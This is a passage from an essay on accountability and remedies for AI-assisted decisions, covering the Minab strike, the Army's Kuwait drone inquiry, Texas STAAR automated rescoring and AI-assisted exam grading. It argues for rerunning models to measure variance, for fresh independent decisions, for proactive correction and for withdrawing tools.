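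If investigators still have the same model, prompt and documents, they can run the case 100 times. If the tool calls the site military in 97 runs, the officer received a typical output, and investigators should check the documents or the prompt. If it does so in only 12 runs, he received an unusual output and should have been told how much the answers vary. Either result helps investigators decide what to fix, though it doesn't show what happened inside the model on the day.

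### Who receives an answer

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. Yet in July President Trump said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what the records contain from the lack of a public answer.

The Kuwait inquiry suggests what a better-placed group can expect. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of the soldiers' families individually, and one relative said her session lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. She said she wished it had given her more than she already had. The families also received a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blanked out, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every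 effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

That report concludes that the Army made every effort to prevent deaths, but it also includes sworn statements from soldiers who had worried about the site's security. Readers can see this conflict only because the Army released some of the evidence along with the conclusion. For an AI-assisted strike, the equivalent would be to release the dates of the sources, the times of the reviews and the number of warnings, even if the images and the target list stay secret.

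### What to do when nobody can explain the decision

Sometimes the record is missing, or contains only an output and an approval. Asking the model for an explanation at that point would only generate new text, which isn't evidence of how the decision was made. The person affected should get a fresh decision from someone who works from the original material and has seen neither the first decision nor the AI's output. If the new marker also gives 58, the student still receives reasons she can examine. The institution should pay for the new decision, since it failed to keep the record.

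A new decision also has to arrive in time. Rescored results in Texas come back weeks after the school year ends, and meanwhile some students believe they have failed. A university that takes four months to re-mark an essay may correct the mark after the student has lost a place on a master's course. Correcting a decision therefore includes correcting its consequences, such as the class of degree, the lost place or the resit, as far as the institution still can.

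Other people affected by the same fault should not have to complain one by one. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that Texas gave about 27,200 students more credit for brief typed answers in a separate review in 2026. The engine had scored none of these answers. Experts had decided that the original rules missed some acceptable answers, and an official gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of what they might accept. The agency raised the scores and updated the schools' ratings without waiting for appeals.

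Withdrawing the tool is the right remedy when an institution knows that many decisions are wrong but not which ones. Suppose examiners re-mark a random 100 of the 5,000 scripts that a tool helped to grade, and find 12 wrong grades. The 95% interval is about 7% to 20%, so between 350 and 1,000 students probably have the wrong grade. The institution should stop using the tool for grades and re-mark the remaining scripts, starting with those near grade boundaries. Before doing either, it should check how often two examiners disagree on the same scripts. If they also differ on 12 in 100, returning to human marking might not reduce the errors.

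An institution can withdraw a tool temporarily. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if its engine stops matching human scorers well enough, then reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. A user of a hosted chatbot cannot reprogram the model, but can stop using it, change the prompt or the product, and repeat the local tests before starting again.

Before a strike, the equivalent of a fresh decision is to take the target off the list until an analyst has assessed it from recent, independent sources. After a strike, no new decision can repair the harm, but the force can still acknowledge what it did, tell the families everything it doesn't need to keep secret, offer payment, and correct the false record. It should also recheck every other target whose file has the same weakness and suspend any function of the tool that staff misunderstood.

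Such reforms do not always last. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of them before the Minab strike.
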